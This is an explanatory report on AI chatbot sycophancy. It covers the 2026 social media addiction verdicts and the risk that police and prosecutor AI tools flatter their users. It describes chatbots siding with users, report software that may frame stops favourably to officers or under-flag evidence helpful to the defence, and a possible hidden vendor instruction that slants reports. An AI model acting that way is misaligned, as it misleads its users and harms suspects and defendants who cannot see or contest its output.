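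The best test would be to give the same personal dilemmas to successive versions of ChatGPT from before and after ads arrived in February 2026, and to compare the versions that free and paying users receive. A steady rise in the endorsement rate after the ads arrived would support Brady and Finkel, though other changes to the models could also cause it. No rise would suggest that other pressures had been stronger so far.

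### Is flattery a design choice?

The security expert Bruce Schneier puts more of the blame on the companies. In *AI Chatbots and Trust*, a blog post of 13 April 2026, he argues that generative AI is not inherently sycophantic. He says companies chose to make chatbots flattering and overconfident, and to have them say "I" as if they were thinking beings, because they expected to profit from it.

Schneier fears that governments will repeat their failure to regulate social media. According to a passage quoted in the post, leaving social media unregulated was the biggest mistake of that period, and Congress is to blame for taking technology companies' money while avoiding laws that would limit them. By the same account, the stakes are higher with AI because social media mostly affects how people communicate, while AI will also affect how they learn, design products, write laws and diagnose diseases.

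"Design decision" is a fair description if it includes decisions not to fix something. Models from the United States, France and China all flattered users in the Stanford tests, which suggests that a shared training method is more to blame than any one company's plan. But the companies chose that method, and they have known what it can do since at least the spring of 2025. Anthropic halved sycophancy in relationship advice, which shows that developers can reduce it, so a company that leaves it alone is choosing to, even if it didn't choose flattery at the start.

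Schneier's worry about regulation already looks partly out of date. State legislatures had passed 16 chatbot laws by August 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT appeared, which is much faster than they regulated social media. He is more accurate about Congress, which had passed none, and about flattery, which the state laws barely mention.

*Fast Company* suggested in April 2026 that sycophancy may be more insidious than filter bubbles, which form when a personalised feed keeps showing people material they agree with and hides the rest. The claim is plausible. A feed selects from other people's posts, so a user can see who wrote a post and look for replies. A chatbot writes something new for one person, in a tone that sounds impartial, and nobody else sees it or can object.

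However, chatbots often contradict their users about facts, and those in the *Financial Times* analysis almost never endorsed conspiracy theories. A person in a perfect filter bubble would never encounter such contradiction. Chatbots may therefore be worse than social media feeds for someone who wants a fair opinion of their own behaviour, but better for someone who is wrong about vaccines.

### Where the comparison is weaker

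Much of Brady and Finkel's account of social media depends on other people, who reward angry posts with likes and then get a distorted picture of what everyone thinks. Neither happens in a private conversation with a chatbot, where the user has no audience to applaud an insult and sees no angry posts from strangers. A chatbot might reward anger by agreeing with it, but that would be a different mechanism and would need its own evidence.

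The two products also seem to hold attention in different ways. Posts that provoke people do well in a feed, while the Stanford participants preferred a chatbot that approved of them. In a 2025 audit of Twitter, Smitha Milli and colleagues found that ranking by engagement promoted angry posts and attacks on the other side, but that users did not prefer the political posts it chose for them. A social media company could therefore improve its feed by asking people what they want to see. Flattery in chatbots may be harder to fix, because people say they want the flattering answer and asking them would not help.

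Businesses also provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue, according to Sacra, and they have good reasons to want accuracy. A law firm that uses a model to check contracts loses money if the model approves a bad clause because a partner sounded confident, and a software company doesn't want an assistant that praises broken code. These customers can test models against each other and switch to a better one.

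Subscriptions are a less convincing safeguard. They free a company from selling its users' attention to advertisers, but people renew subscriptions to products they enjoy, and many enjoy being told they were right. A company could also sell a frank model to businesses and a flattering one to everyone else. Revenue from business customers therefore protects ordinary users from flattery only as long as both groups get much the same model, trained towards the same goals.

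### Did social media polarise people in the first place?

Researchers still disagree about how much social media polarised Americans, although Brady and Finkel's headline presents the effect as settled. They disagree mostly about its influence on people's attitudes. There is better evidence that engagement-based ranking promotes divisive posts, as it did in the Twitter audit.

The largest test of ranking itself took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, gave some consenting users a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, which supports the claim that ranking increases engagement. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content. But they became no less polarised in their opinions on political issues or their feelings about the other party.

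Three months may be too short to undo the effects of several years, and everyone the participants knew was still using the ordinary feed. Critics also point out that Meta was taking emergency measures against misinformation at the time, which may have made the ordinary feed less harmful than usual.

Other experiments did find effects. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to stop using Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The participants' views on policy became less polarised, though they also knew less about the news. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported an experiment that changed how much hostile political content people saw on X over ten days. Seeing less of it made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel colder by a similar amount.

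Together, these experiments suggest that hostile posts affect people, but that changing the ranking of a whole feed doesn't reliably change their politics within a few months. The experiments can't show what social media did to a country over 15 years, because no comparable country went without it.

This weakens Brady and Finkel's historical argument more than their argument about incentives. Companies ranked posts by engagement, and divisive posts benefited. But if experts still can't agree on how that affected public opinion, the history of social media is a poor basis for predicting how advertising will affect chatbot users' opinions.

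### What did the juries decide in March 2026?

The court cases concern harm to young people, not polarisation. The plaintiff in Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, which automatically starts the next video. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial.

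On 25 March the jury found that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had designed their platforms negligently and failed to warn users of the dangers, according to KSL's *Meta asks California judge to throw out landmark social media addiction verdict*. It found that this negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta to pay 70% and YouTube 30%. It also found that the companies had acted with malice, according to KFI AM 640's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026), and added $3 million in punitive damages.

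The New Mexico jury had reached its verdict a day earlier, in the state's case against Meta alone. It ordered the company to pay $375 million under consumer protection law for misrepresenting how safe Instagram and Facebook were for young users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). In August the judge ordered Meta to protect its youngest users and pay another $567 million, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*.

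These cases can be hard to tell apart in later coverage, particularly because New Mexico won a much larger penalty from Meta in October over a different issue.

| Case | What it was about | Amount | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, one young woman | Negligent design and failure to warn | $6 million | Meta and YouTube have appealed |
| New Mexico, child safety | Misleading the public about safety | $942 million | Judge has ordered protective measures |
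| Nearly all US states and territories | Harm to teenagers | Up to $18 billion | Meta settled in August |
| New Mexico, privacy | Misleading users about privacy and moderation | $25 billion | Meta says it will appeal |

Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) describes the privacy penalty, which is not directly relevant to addictive design or chatbots.

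No second jury has yet tested the Los Angeles verdict. The next two teenagers whose cases courts had selected for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled with all the companies, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026). Another Los Angeles trial, over the claims of two more teenagers, began in late October. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that Meta settled with the second of them on 30 October and Snap settled with both on 2 November. Thousands of similar lawsuits remain.

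The settlement with the states probably matters more to Meta than either March verdict. The $17 billion settlement ended a federal trial at which Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Meta also agreed to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. Meta made about $60 billion in profit in 2025, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026), so the $942 million in the New Mexico safety case equals about six days' profit. The settlement could cost more than three months' profit, which is enough for a company to consider when it designs its next product.

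### Could the same reasoning reach chatbots?

The Los Angeles verdict doesn't bind other courts, and an appeal could overturn it. If the verdict stands, some of the reasoning behind it should apply to chatbots, though that reasoning fits flattery less well than autoplay.

The companies' main defence was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post. Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected this defence in June. She held that the law doesn't address companies' own design choices, and noted that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content, according to American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026). She also rejected a First Amendment defence, according to Daily Journal's *Judge upholds $6M social media addiction verdict against Meta, YouTube* (2026).

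Section 230 may help AI companies even less than it helps social media companies. The law concerns other people's words, but an AI company's own model writes the chatbot's replies, so it is hard to see how the law would straightforwardly cover them. Kuhl had no reason to rule on this.

The instruction to ignore content is a bigger obstacle for anyone suing over flattery, because a jury can judge autoplay without watching the videos but has to read what the chatbot wrote to judge flattery. The verdict would extend more easily to features that don't depend on the chatbot's words, such as notifications that prompt users to return.

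Even for social media, the line between design and content is not very clear, since an endless feed would not hook anyone if the posts were dull. *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (Techdirt, 2026), though unsympathetic to Meta, warned supporters of the verdicts to think about what they were endorsing. If the appeal court decides that the jury punished the companies for content rather than design, a case about flattery would be much harder to win.

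A plaintiff could try to avoid the problem by suing over how the company trained the chatbot instead of what it said. Rewarding a model for thumbs-up ratings and releasing it without testing for sycophancy are both design choices. The GPT-4o update would be useful evidence, because OpenAI released it despite some expert testers' doubts. But the plaintiff would still have to show that the design choice caused the harm, and the obvious evidence for that would be the chatbot's replies.

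The injury would also have to be serious. Kaley persuaded a jury that the platforms had contributed to her mental health problems from childhood, so the verdict is more likely to help families who say a chatbot encouraged a suicide than an adult who received bad advice about a quarrel. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents Kaley, also acts for parents of children harmed by AI platforms, according to its *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026).

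The New Mexico safety case may be the more useful model for lawsuits over flattery, because it depended on what Meta had told the public. A state would need to show that a company's own research contradicted a public promise, such as an advertisement calling a chatbot impartial after internal tests had shown that it routinely sided with users. The state wouldn't need to prove that flattery is a defective design or that it damaged a particular person's health.

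## Why did the debate reach police and prosecutors' software?

Laperruque, a privacy specialist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, wrote in Tech Policy Press on 5 August 2026 that software that flatters a police officer may harm a suspect who never sees what the officer typed. A flattering answer about a family quarrel, by contrast, mainly affects the person who asked for it and the people close to them. The article quotes the Stanford study's statement that "The very feature that causes harm also drives engagement" and applies it to AI tools that companies sell to police and prosecutors.

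Thompson had already raised this worry in December 2025, warning readers of *Criminal Legal News* in *Police AI and “Sycophancy”* that evidence tools might give police the answers they want. Civil liberties groups had objected to AI-written police reports for longer, mostly because of errors and secrecy. The American Civil Liberties Union pointed out in a white paper (ACLU, 2024) that a police report is often the only official account of an incident.

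Laperruque's argument is plausible but untested. The article cites no measurement of sycophancy in any of the products it names, and the published tests of police report software were for other faults. The best reason to take the argument seriously is that the main safeguard is an officer's own review of the draft, which is poorly suited to catching errors that favour the officer.

### What the three tools do

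Laperruque's first example is Draft One, which writes police reports. Its maker, Axon, also sells Tasers and body cameras. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process:

1. The officer stops recording, and Axon's system uploads and transcribes the body camera's audio.
2. The officer selects one or more recordings, enters the type of incident and the level of charge, and can add details by speaking or typing.
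3. A language model writes a narrative of up to about 800 words, leaving bracketed gaps where the audio lacks a necessary fact.
4. The officer edits the draft and signs a statement that it accurately represents what they remember.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group, reported that Draft One worked only from what people said on the recording and did not process the video. By May 2026 officers had more influence over the draft, because the model could also use their notes and, in Axon's records system, whatever they had entered elsewhere in the report. If the department allows it, an officer can now generate a narrative from their own account without a recording.

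Truleo's software works at a later stage, turning an investigator's case files into summaries, timelines and possible leads. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) quotes a description that adds "recommended investigative next steps" to these outputs.

Thomson Reuters makes CoCounsel Legal for lawyers and offers a version to prosecutors. The software summarises evidence, picks out key facts from discovery (material the two sides exchange before trial) and researches legal questions about evidence. It can also draft charging documents and plea agreements.

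### How flattery could affect a case

Laperruque expects officers to prefer software that makes their conduct look calm and professional. This preference could matter most for Terry stops, named after a 1968 Supreme Court case, in which an officer briefly detains someone without enough evidence for an arrest. Such a stop is lawful only if specific facts gave the officer reasonable suspicion of a crime.

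Suppose a man sees a patrol car and crosses the road. A report that he "crossed the road" gives little reason to stop him, but a report that he "took evasive action on seeing police" gives a better reason. The officer may honestly have seen it that way. But if the software produced the phrase because officers tend to like such phrases, it would be supplying part of the legal justification for the stop.

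A draft can also favour the officer without any sycophancy. EFF had earlier asked what Draft One would write if an officer said aloud that a suspect had a gun: that the officer said so, or that the suspect was in fact armed. Axon encourages officers to narrate what they see and decide while the camera is running, so this choice probably arises often.

The danger for investigators is a summary that confirms what they already suspect. Laperruque asks how these tools will present evidence if their makers design them to provide a culprit. Batista and Griffiths' puzzle experiment gives this concern some support, since a detective with the wrong suspect could likewise become more confident without getting closer to the answer.

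The wording of an investigator's request may make a large difference. Truleo encourages police to ask "scan the case - what am I missing?", which invites the software to disagree. The UK AI Security Institute's experiments on phrasing suggest that a detective who writes "I'm sure it was the boyfriend, summarise the evidence" would be taking a bigger risk with the same software.

Prosecutors must disclose evidence favourable to the defendant that could affect the verdict or the sentence. Lawyers call this Brady material, after another Supreme Court case. Laperruque fears that an assistant built to please prosecutors would classify too little evidence as Brady material. For example, a witness might first have described a tall attacker when the defendant is short. If the software labelled the discrepancy minor and the prosecutor agreed, the defence might never learn of it. This would be the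 hardest of the three dangers for anyone outside the prosecutor's office to discover.

### Do the products learn from the police?

Laperruque blames the same preference training that can make general chatbots flattering. It could make police software flattering only if the vendor adjusted the product based on what officers like.

Axon's statements about its use of customer data have changed over time or apply to different things. In *Reporting Live*, an interview with the trade site Officer.com, the company said that Draft One is "not learning from customers data". A spokesperson told Westword, a Denver newspaper, that Axon avoids using customer data "whenever possible" and has a voluntary programme through which agencies can share it.

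Axon's *FAQ* (2025) describes one use of that programme. A language model compares Draft One's drafts with the reports officers finally submit, removes personal information and summarises the changes. Axon uses the summaries to improve the product. One category of change covers procedural and legal details that reinforce "the report's legal robustness". An officer who adds the reason for a stop is only doing the job properly, but software that learned from thousands of such edits to suggest reasons would be close to what Laperruque fears.

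In a later plan that goes further, Axon is building a way for Draft One to learn each agency's preferences automatically from its officers' edits, according to its *Detailed Description of Use Case*. According to the document, this covers only style and formatting, and Axon keeps only rules that appear in more than 60% of the agency's pairs of drafts and final reports.

Axon adopted the 60% threshold to protect privacy, but it would also block some kinds of flattery. If 3% of an agency's reports describe officers using force, and the officers always soften the description, the pattern appears in only 3% of the pairs and the system discards it. The threshold offers less protection against a general habit. A second AI pass merges specific rules into broader themes before the system applies the threshold, and a theme such as "describe the officer's decisions confidently" could pass. Axon also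 plans to review the rules periodically, and its staff might notice such a rule.

Officers can also give Axon direct feedback by rating the software's suggestions with stars and filling in a survey when they discard a draft. The guide says this feedback helps improve Draft One but doesn't say how. The survey could therefore lead the software to flatter officers, but it isn't evidence that this has happened.

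### What the underlying model brings with it

The products could also be sycophantic from the start. An Axon manager quoted in Popular Science's *Cops are using AI software to write police reports* said that Draft One uses the "same underlying technology as ChatGPT". Many competitors have also added police features to a general-purpose model, according to *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit that promotes the use of science in government.

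Axon has turned down the model's "creativity dial" to keep reports factual. This probably refers to temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely word. A low temperature makes the output more predictable, but if the most likely wording favours the officer, the model will use that wording more often.

We can't infer from the Stanford rates how often Draft One would favour an officer. In the study, chatbots judged people's behaviour, whereas nobody asks Draft One whether a stop was right. The recording also includes the other person's voice, which the Reddit posts lacked. A model that has to summarise both sides of a conversation has less room to flatter one of them.

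That constraint is weaker when important events made no sound. If a man raised his hands, the transcript may not show it, and the model has to leave a gap or rely on the officer's notes. With no recording, the model has only the officer's account, which is much closer to a one-sided story on r/AmITheAsshole.

Case summaries have a similar problem, because police wrote much of the file. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns that a model may reproduce victim-blaming language from officers' statements. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries* adds that generative AI tends to make a text's tone more extreme, in either direction, and so could amplify a subtle bias. A detective whose own notes contained the bias would see it confirmed, even if the software had no tendency to flatter.

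The Stanford findings apply most clearly when an officer uses an ordinary chatbot. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a US immigration agent used ChatGPT to produce reports, and the judge remarked that this "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports". The federation's memo recommends that departments ban officers from using public AI tools for this work.

### What tests have found

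Axon's main evidence that Draft One writes fair reports is a double-blind study, in which reviewers didn't know which reports AI had helped to write. According to Axon's *Study Overview*, 24 outside experts in policing, criminal law and equity rated 118 narratives. Officers wrote half of them alone and produced the rest by editing Draft One's drafts. Each narrative received two sets of ratings from 1 to 5.

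Reports written with and without Draft One scored almost the same for neutrality (4.13 and 4.12) and objectivity (4.12 and 4.11). The AI-assisted reports were clearer and used more suitable language. They also used fewer strongly physical words about suspects, such as "run" instead of "walk", scoring 0.76 on Axon's measure against 1.9 for the officers' own reports.

These results count somewhat against the idea that Draft One makes reports more hostile to suspects. Reports written without AI are also the right comparison, because officers have the same reasons to justify a stop whether or not they use it. But Axon ran the study and selected the reports, and the reviewers did not check them against the recordings, so they could spot loaded words but not missing facts. The count of physical words covered only suspects, so it could not show whether Draft One described officers too kindly.

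High scores for neutrality are weak evidence that software doesn't flatter its users, because flattery can sound impartial, as it often did in the Stanford study. A police report could be neutral in tone and still omit that the suspect had asked to leave.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran the most relevant independent tests in 2025. According to the Federation of American Scientists' memo, whose author organised the project, the team produced reports with three kinds of generative AI and found material errors. In one assault case, the model's input gave no reason why the victim had not gone to a medical facility, but the report stated that the victim had refused to go. That mistake makes the authorities look less neglectful, but one example can't show whether errors tend to favour the police.

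The team then asked experienced officers to correct reports containing planted errors. The officers missed many of the errors, including a false statement that a suspect had been holding a knife. This was a university exercise, and the officers had not been trained to edit AI's writing, so trained officers working on a real case might do better.

### Can officers correct a flattering draft?

Axon answers most criticism by saying that a human checks every report. In a statement to Ars Technica, published in *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, it stresses that officers remain fully responsible for the content. Microsoft, in an account of Axon's work, adds that Axon has calibrated the model to avoid speculation and embellishment.

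Reviewing AI-generated police reports works well for catching errors that would embarrass the officer. In Utah, a body camera picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, and the AI-generated report described the officer turning into a frog. Police Professional's *AI-powered policing is endangering public trust* (2026), an article by two Canadian academics, asks how many less obvious errors get through.

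Flattery would be among the hardest errors to catch this way, because an officer who would delete the frog has little reason to question a sentence saying that they "calmly explained the reason for the stop". The officer may also come to remember the stop that way. The Federation of American Scientists' memo suggests that departments consider having officers write down their own observations before they see the AI's version.

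Axon offers departments two settings to encourage careful reading. One inserts absurd statements, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, which the officer must remove before submitting the report. According to the memo, this probably doesn't train officers to notice realistic mistakes. The other requires officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words, but moving words around counts as a change. An officer could meet either requirement without making the report any less flattering.

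Errors can also hurt the police. Prosecutors in King County, which includes Seattle, refuse to accept narratives written with AI. In a memo, they describe an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who was not at the scene, and warn that officers who certify reports with such errors will face consequences in court. Defence lawyers could raise the false certification whenever the officer who made it testified. This gives departments a good reason to want accurate reports, but less reason to worry about flattering ones, because a court is far more likely to find out that an officer was absent than that a description was too generous.

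### The vendor's own interests

AI-assisted police reports might also favor the company that made the software. Writing for the ACLU in August, Stanley (2026) argued in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* that vendors have the motive and the means to distort reports.

Companies that sell report-writing software have a motive to slant the reports because they also sell police other equipment. Years ago, Vigilant Solutions, a maker of licence plate readers, advised police in a training slideshow to leave the technology out of their reports when they could. Motorola Solutions bought Vigilant in 2019 and now sells software that drafts police reports. Axon, which makes Draft One, also sells Tasers, drones and licence plate readers. Either company could in principle instruct its model to leave its products out of reports or describe them favourably. Stanley doubts that any company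 does this yet, but compares the risk to Volkswagen's use of hidden code to cheat emissions tests.

The report would favour the vendor, not the user, so this isn't sycophancy. In some cases, though, the same report would suit both. After a controversial Taser incident, the officer would like the report to show that using the weapon was justified, and Axon would like it to show that the weapon worked safely. A test for sycophancy checks whether an answer changes with the user's views, so it could miss a hidden instruction about Tasers that affected every user's report in the same way. To detect it, testers would have to compare reports with the recordings or inspect the company's instructions to its model.

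### The case for the tools

Police departments mainly want to save time. In a survey cited in the Federation of American Scientists' memo, 62% of officers spent more than two hours a day on reports. Many departments can't fill their vacancies, and Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026) describes some in Michigan that are turning to Draft One for this reason. Axon advertises that Draft One can halve the time needed to write a report.

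Independent evidence for this saving is poor. According to the memo, the most rigorous study to date found no reduction in time. A 2026 journal article by Ian Adams and colleagues, listed in *From Weapons to Events* (2026), is subtitled "Artificial Intelligence Does Not Improve Police Report Writing Speed". Individual officers report large savings, and the effect may depend on the department and the kind of incident. But if careful review takes as long as writing, the departments that save the most time may be doing so by checking reports less carefully.

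The software might also make reports clearer, which would help prosecutors, defence lawyers and the public. By reading a whole case file, it might find a witness whom a detective overlooked, including one who helps the suspect. City Journal's *Police Tech's PR Problem* (2026), a newsletter sympathetic to police technology, argues that police can have such tools only with strong safeguards. It cites a National Policing Institute report on 13 agencies, about four-fifths of which had deployed at least one AI tool. Two-fifths of the agencies had given nobody AI-specific training.

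### Disclosure and first drafts

State laws on AI-written reports mostly address secrecy. EFF found in July 2025 that Axon's Draft One did not save its original drafts, so nobody could later tell which words came from the model. An Axon product manager had said this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers. The Lafayette police in Indiana, one of Axon's most prominent customers, could not list the reports written with Draft One.

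According to Kiowa County Press, Utah was the first state to require police to disclose their use of AI in reports, and California became the second in October 2025. The table compares their laws with a Virginia bill. It uses EFF's summary of Utah's law, the text of California's law in AGORA's *California SB 524*, and the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1294* (2026) as introduced in January.

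| | Utah SB 180 | California SB 524 | Virginia HB 1294 (as introduced) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report must disclose AI use | Yes | Yes, naming the program | Yes, naming the program and its role |
| Officer must confirm accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agency must keep the first AI draft | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rules cover AI that generates leads | No | No | Yes |

Police organisations, including the Peace Officers Research Association of California, opposed the California law, according to the California State Assembly. EFF had pointed out that Axon's Draft One could not comply with the bill because it deleted its drafts. Axon then announced a feature for December 2025 that keeps them, and in its guide it attributes the change to new legislation.

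Laperruque's statement in August 2026 that there is "no way to audit" Draft One is partly out of date, because departments can turn on a feature that lets them compare the original draft with the final report. But the feature is off by default and available only in the United States. California departments have a legal reason to turn it on, but those elsewhere may not. In *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape*, Felix, Kanewske and Elliott (2026) advise police leaders in other states to prepare for similar rules.

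An auditor checking the first draft for sycophancy would still lack important evidence, because Axon does not store what the officer said or typed to the software before it wrote the draft. The audit trail does record whether the officer added anything. But if the draft calls a man "aggressive", the auditor can't tell whether the word came from the officer or from sycophancy in the model. California's law requires a record of the video and audio footage used, but does not mention typed notes.

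California's law also covers only systems that draft reports from recordings or dictation, so it does not apply to Truleo's case summaries or CoCounsel's review of evidence. The Virginia bill would cover AI that helps an investigation by generating leads. It exempts document management tools that do not materially alter investigations, and a vendor might claim that exemption for its summaries. The bill's disclosure rules apply to police, so it would probably not require a prosecutor to disclose using AI to look for Brady material.

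### Testing or a pause?

Laperruque wants independent experts to test police AI for sycophancy, bias and accuracy before departments rely on it, and to keep testing it afterwards. Vendors may resist this testing. The article cites Clearview AI, ShotSpotter and Amazon's Rekognition as earlier cases in which companies opposed critical testing of police products.

The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes a way to pay for such work. The United States has about 18,000 law enforcement agencies, and roughly three-quarters of them have fewer than 25 officers, so few could test software themselves. Under the proposal, the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department, would evaluate each product and publish the results, as the government already does for facial recognition. The memo also recommends that departments begin with low-risk reports and check their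 quality regularly. Boulder's police, for example, have tried comparing reports with video each month. The memo is about errors and bias in general, but testers could also check for sycophancy at little extra cost.

A useful test would hold the evidence constant and change only what the user seems to want. For Draft One, testers could submit the same recording with notes calling a stop routine, then with notes insisting it was fully justified. It would be a bad sign if the second draft added facts found in neither the recording nor the notes. For CoCounsel, they could plant one piece of evidence favorable to the defendant in each of 200 case files. If the software flagged 180 of them for a neutral user but 150 for a prosecutor who called the case watertight, the difference of 15 percentage points would measure how much the prosecutor's stated view affected the results.

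Laperruque also suggests that it may be best to pause buying and using these tools, especially those that nobody has tried in less serious settings. The Canadian academics go further and call for a ban on police use of AI in Canada, where the national police force recently completed a trial of AI-drafted reports. Sycophancy alone is a weak argument for either proposal, since nobody has yet shown that these products are sycophantic. The finding that officers overlook serious mistakes in drafts is a stronger reason to wait, at least in cases where someone could go to prison.

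Axon blocks Draft One by default for felonies and for any incident that ends in an arrest, but departments can remove the block. A state could make the block mandatory until independent testers had published their results. That pause would be much narrower than the one Laperruque has in mind, and it would not cover many Terry stops. An officer who stops someone, finds nothing and lets them go could still use Draft One to explain the stop, and a judge would be unlikely ever to examine the report because there would be no prosecution.
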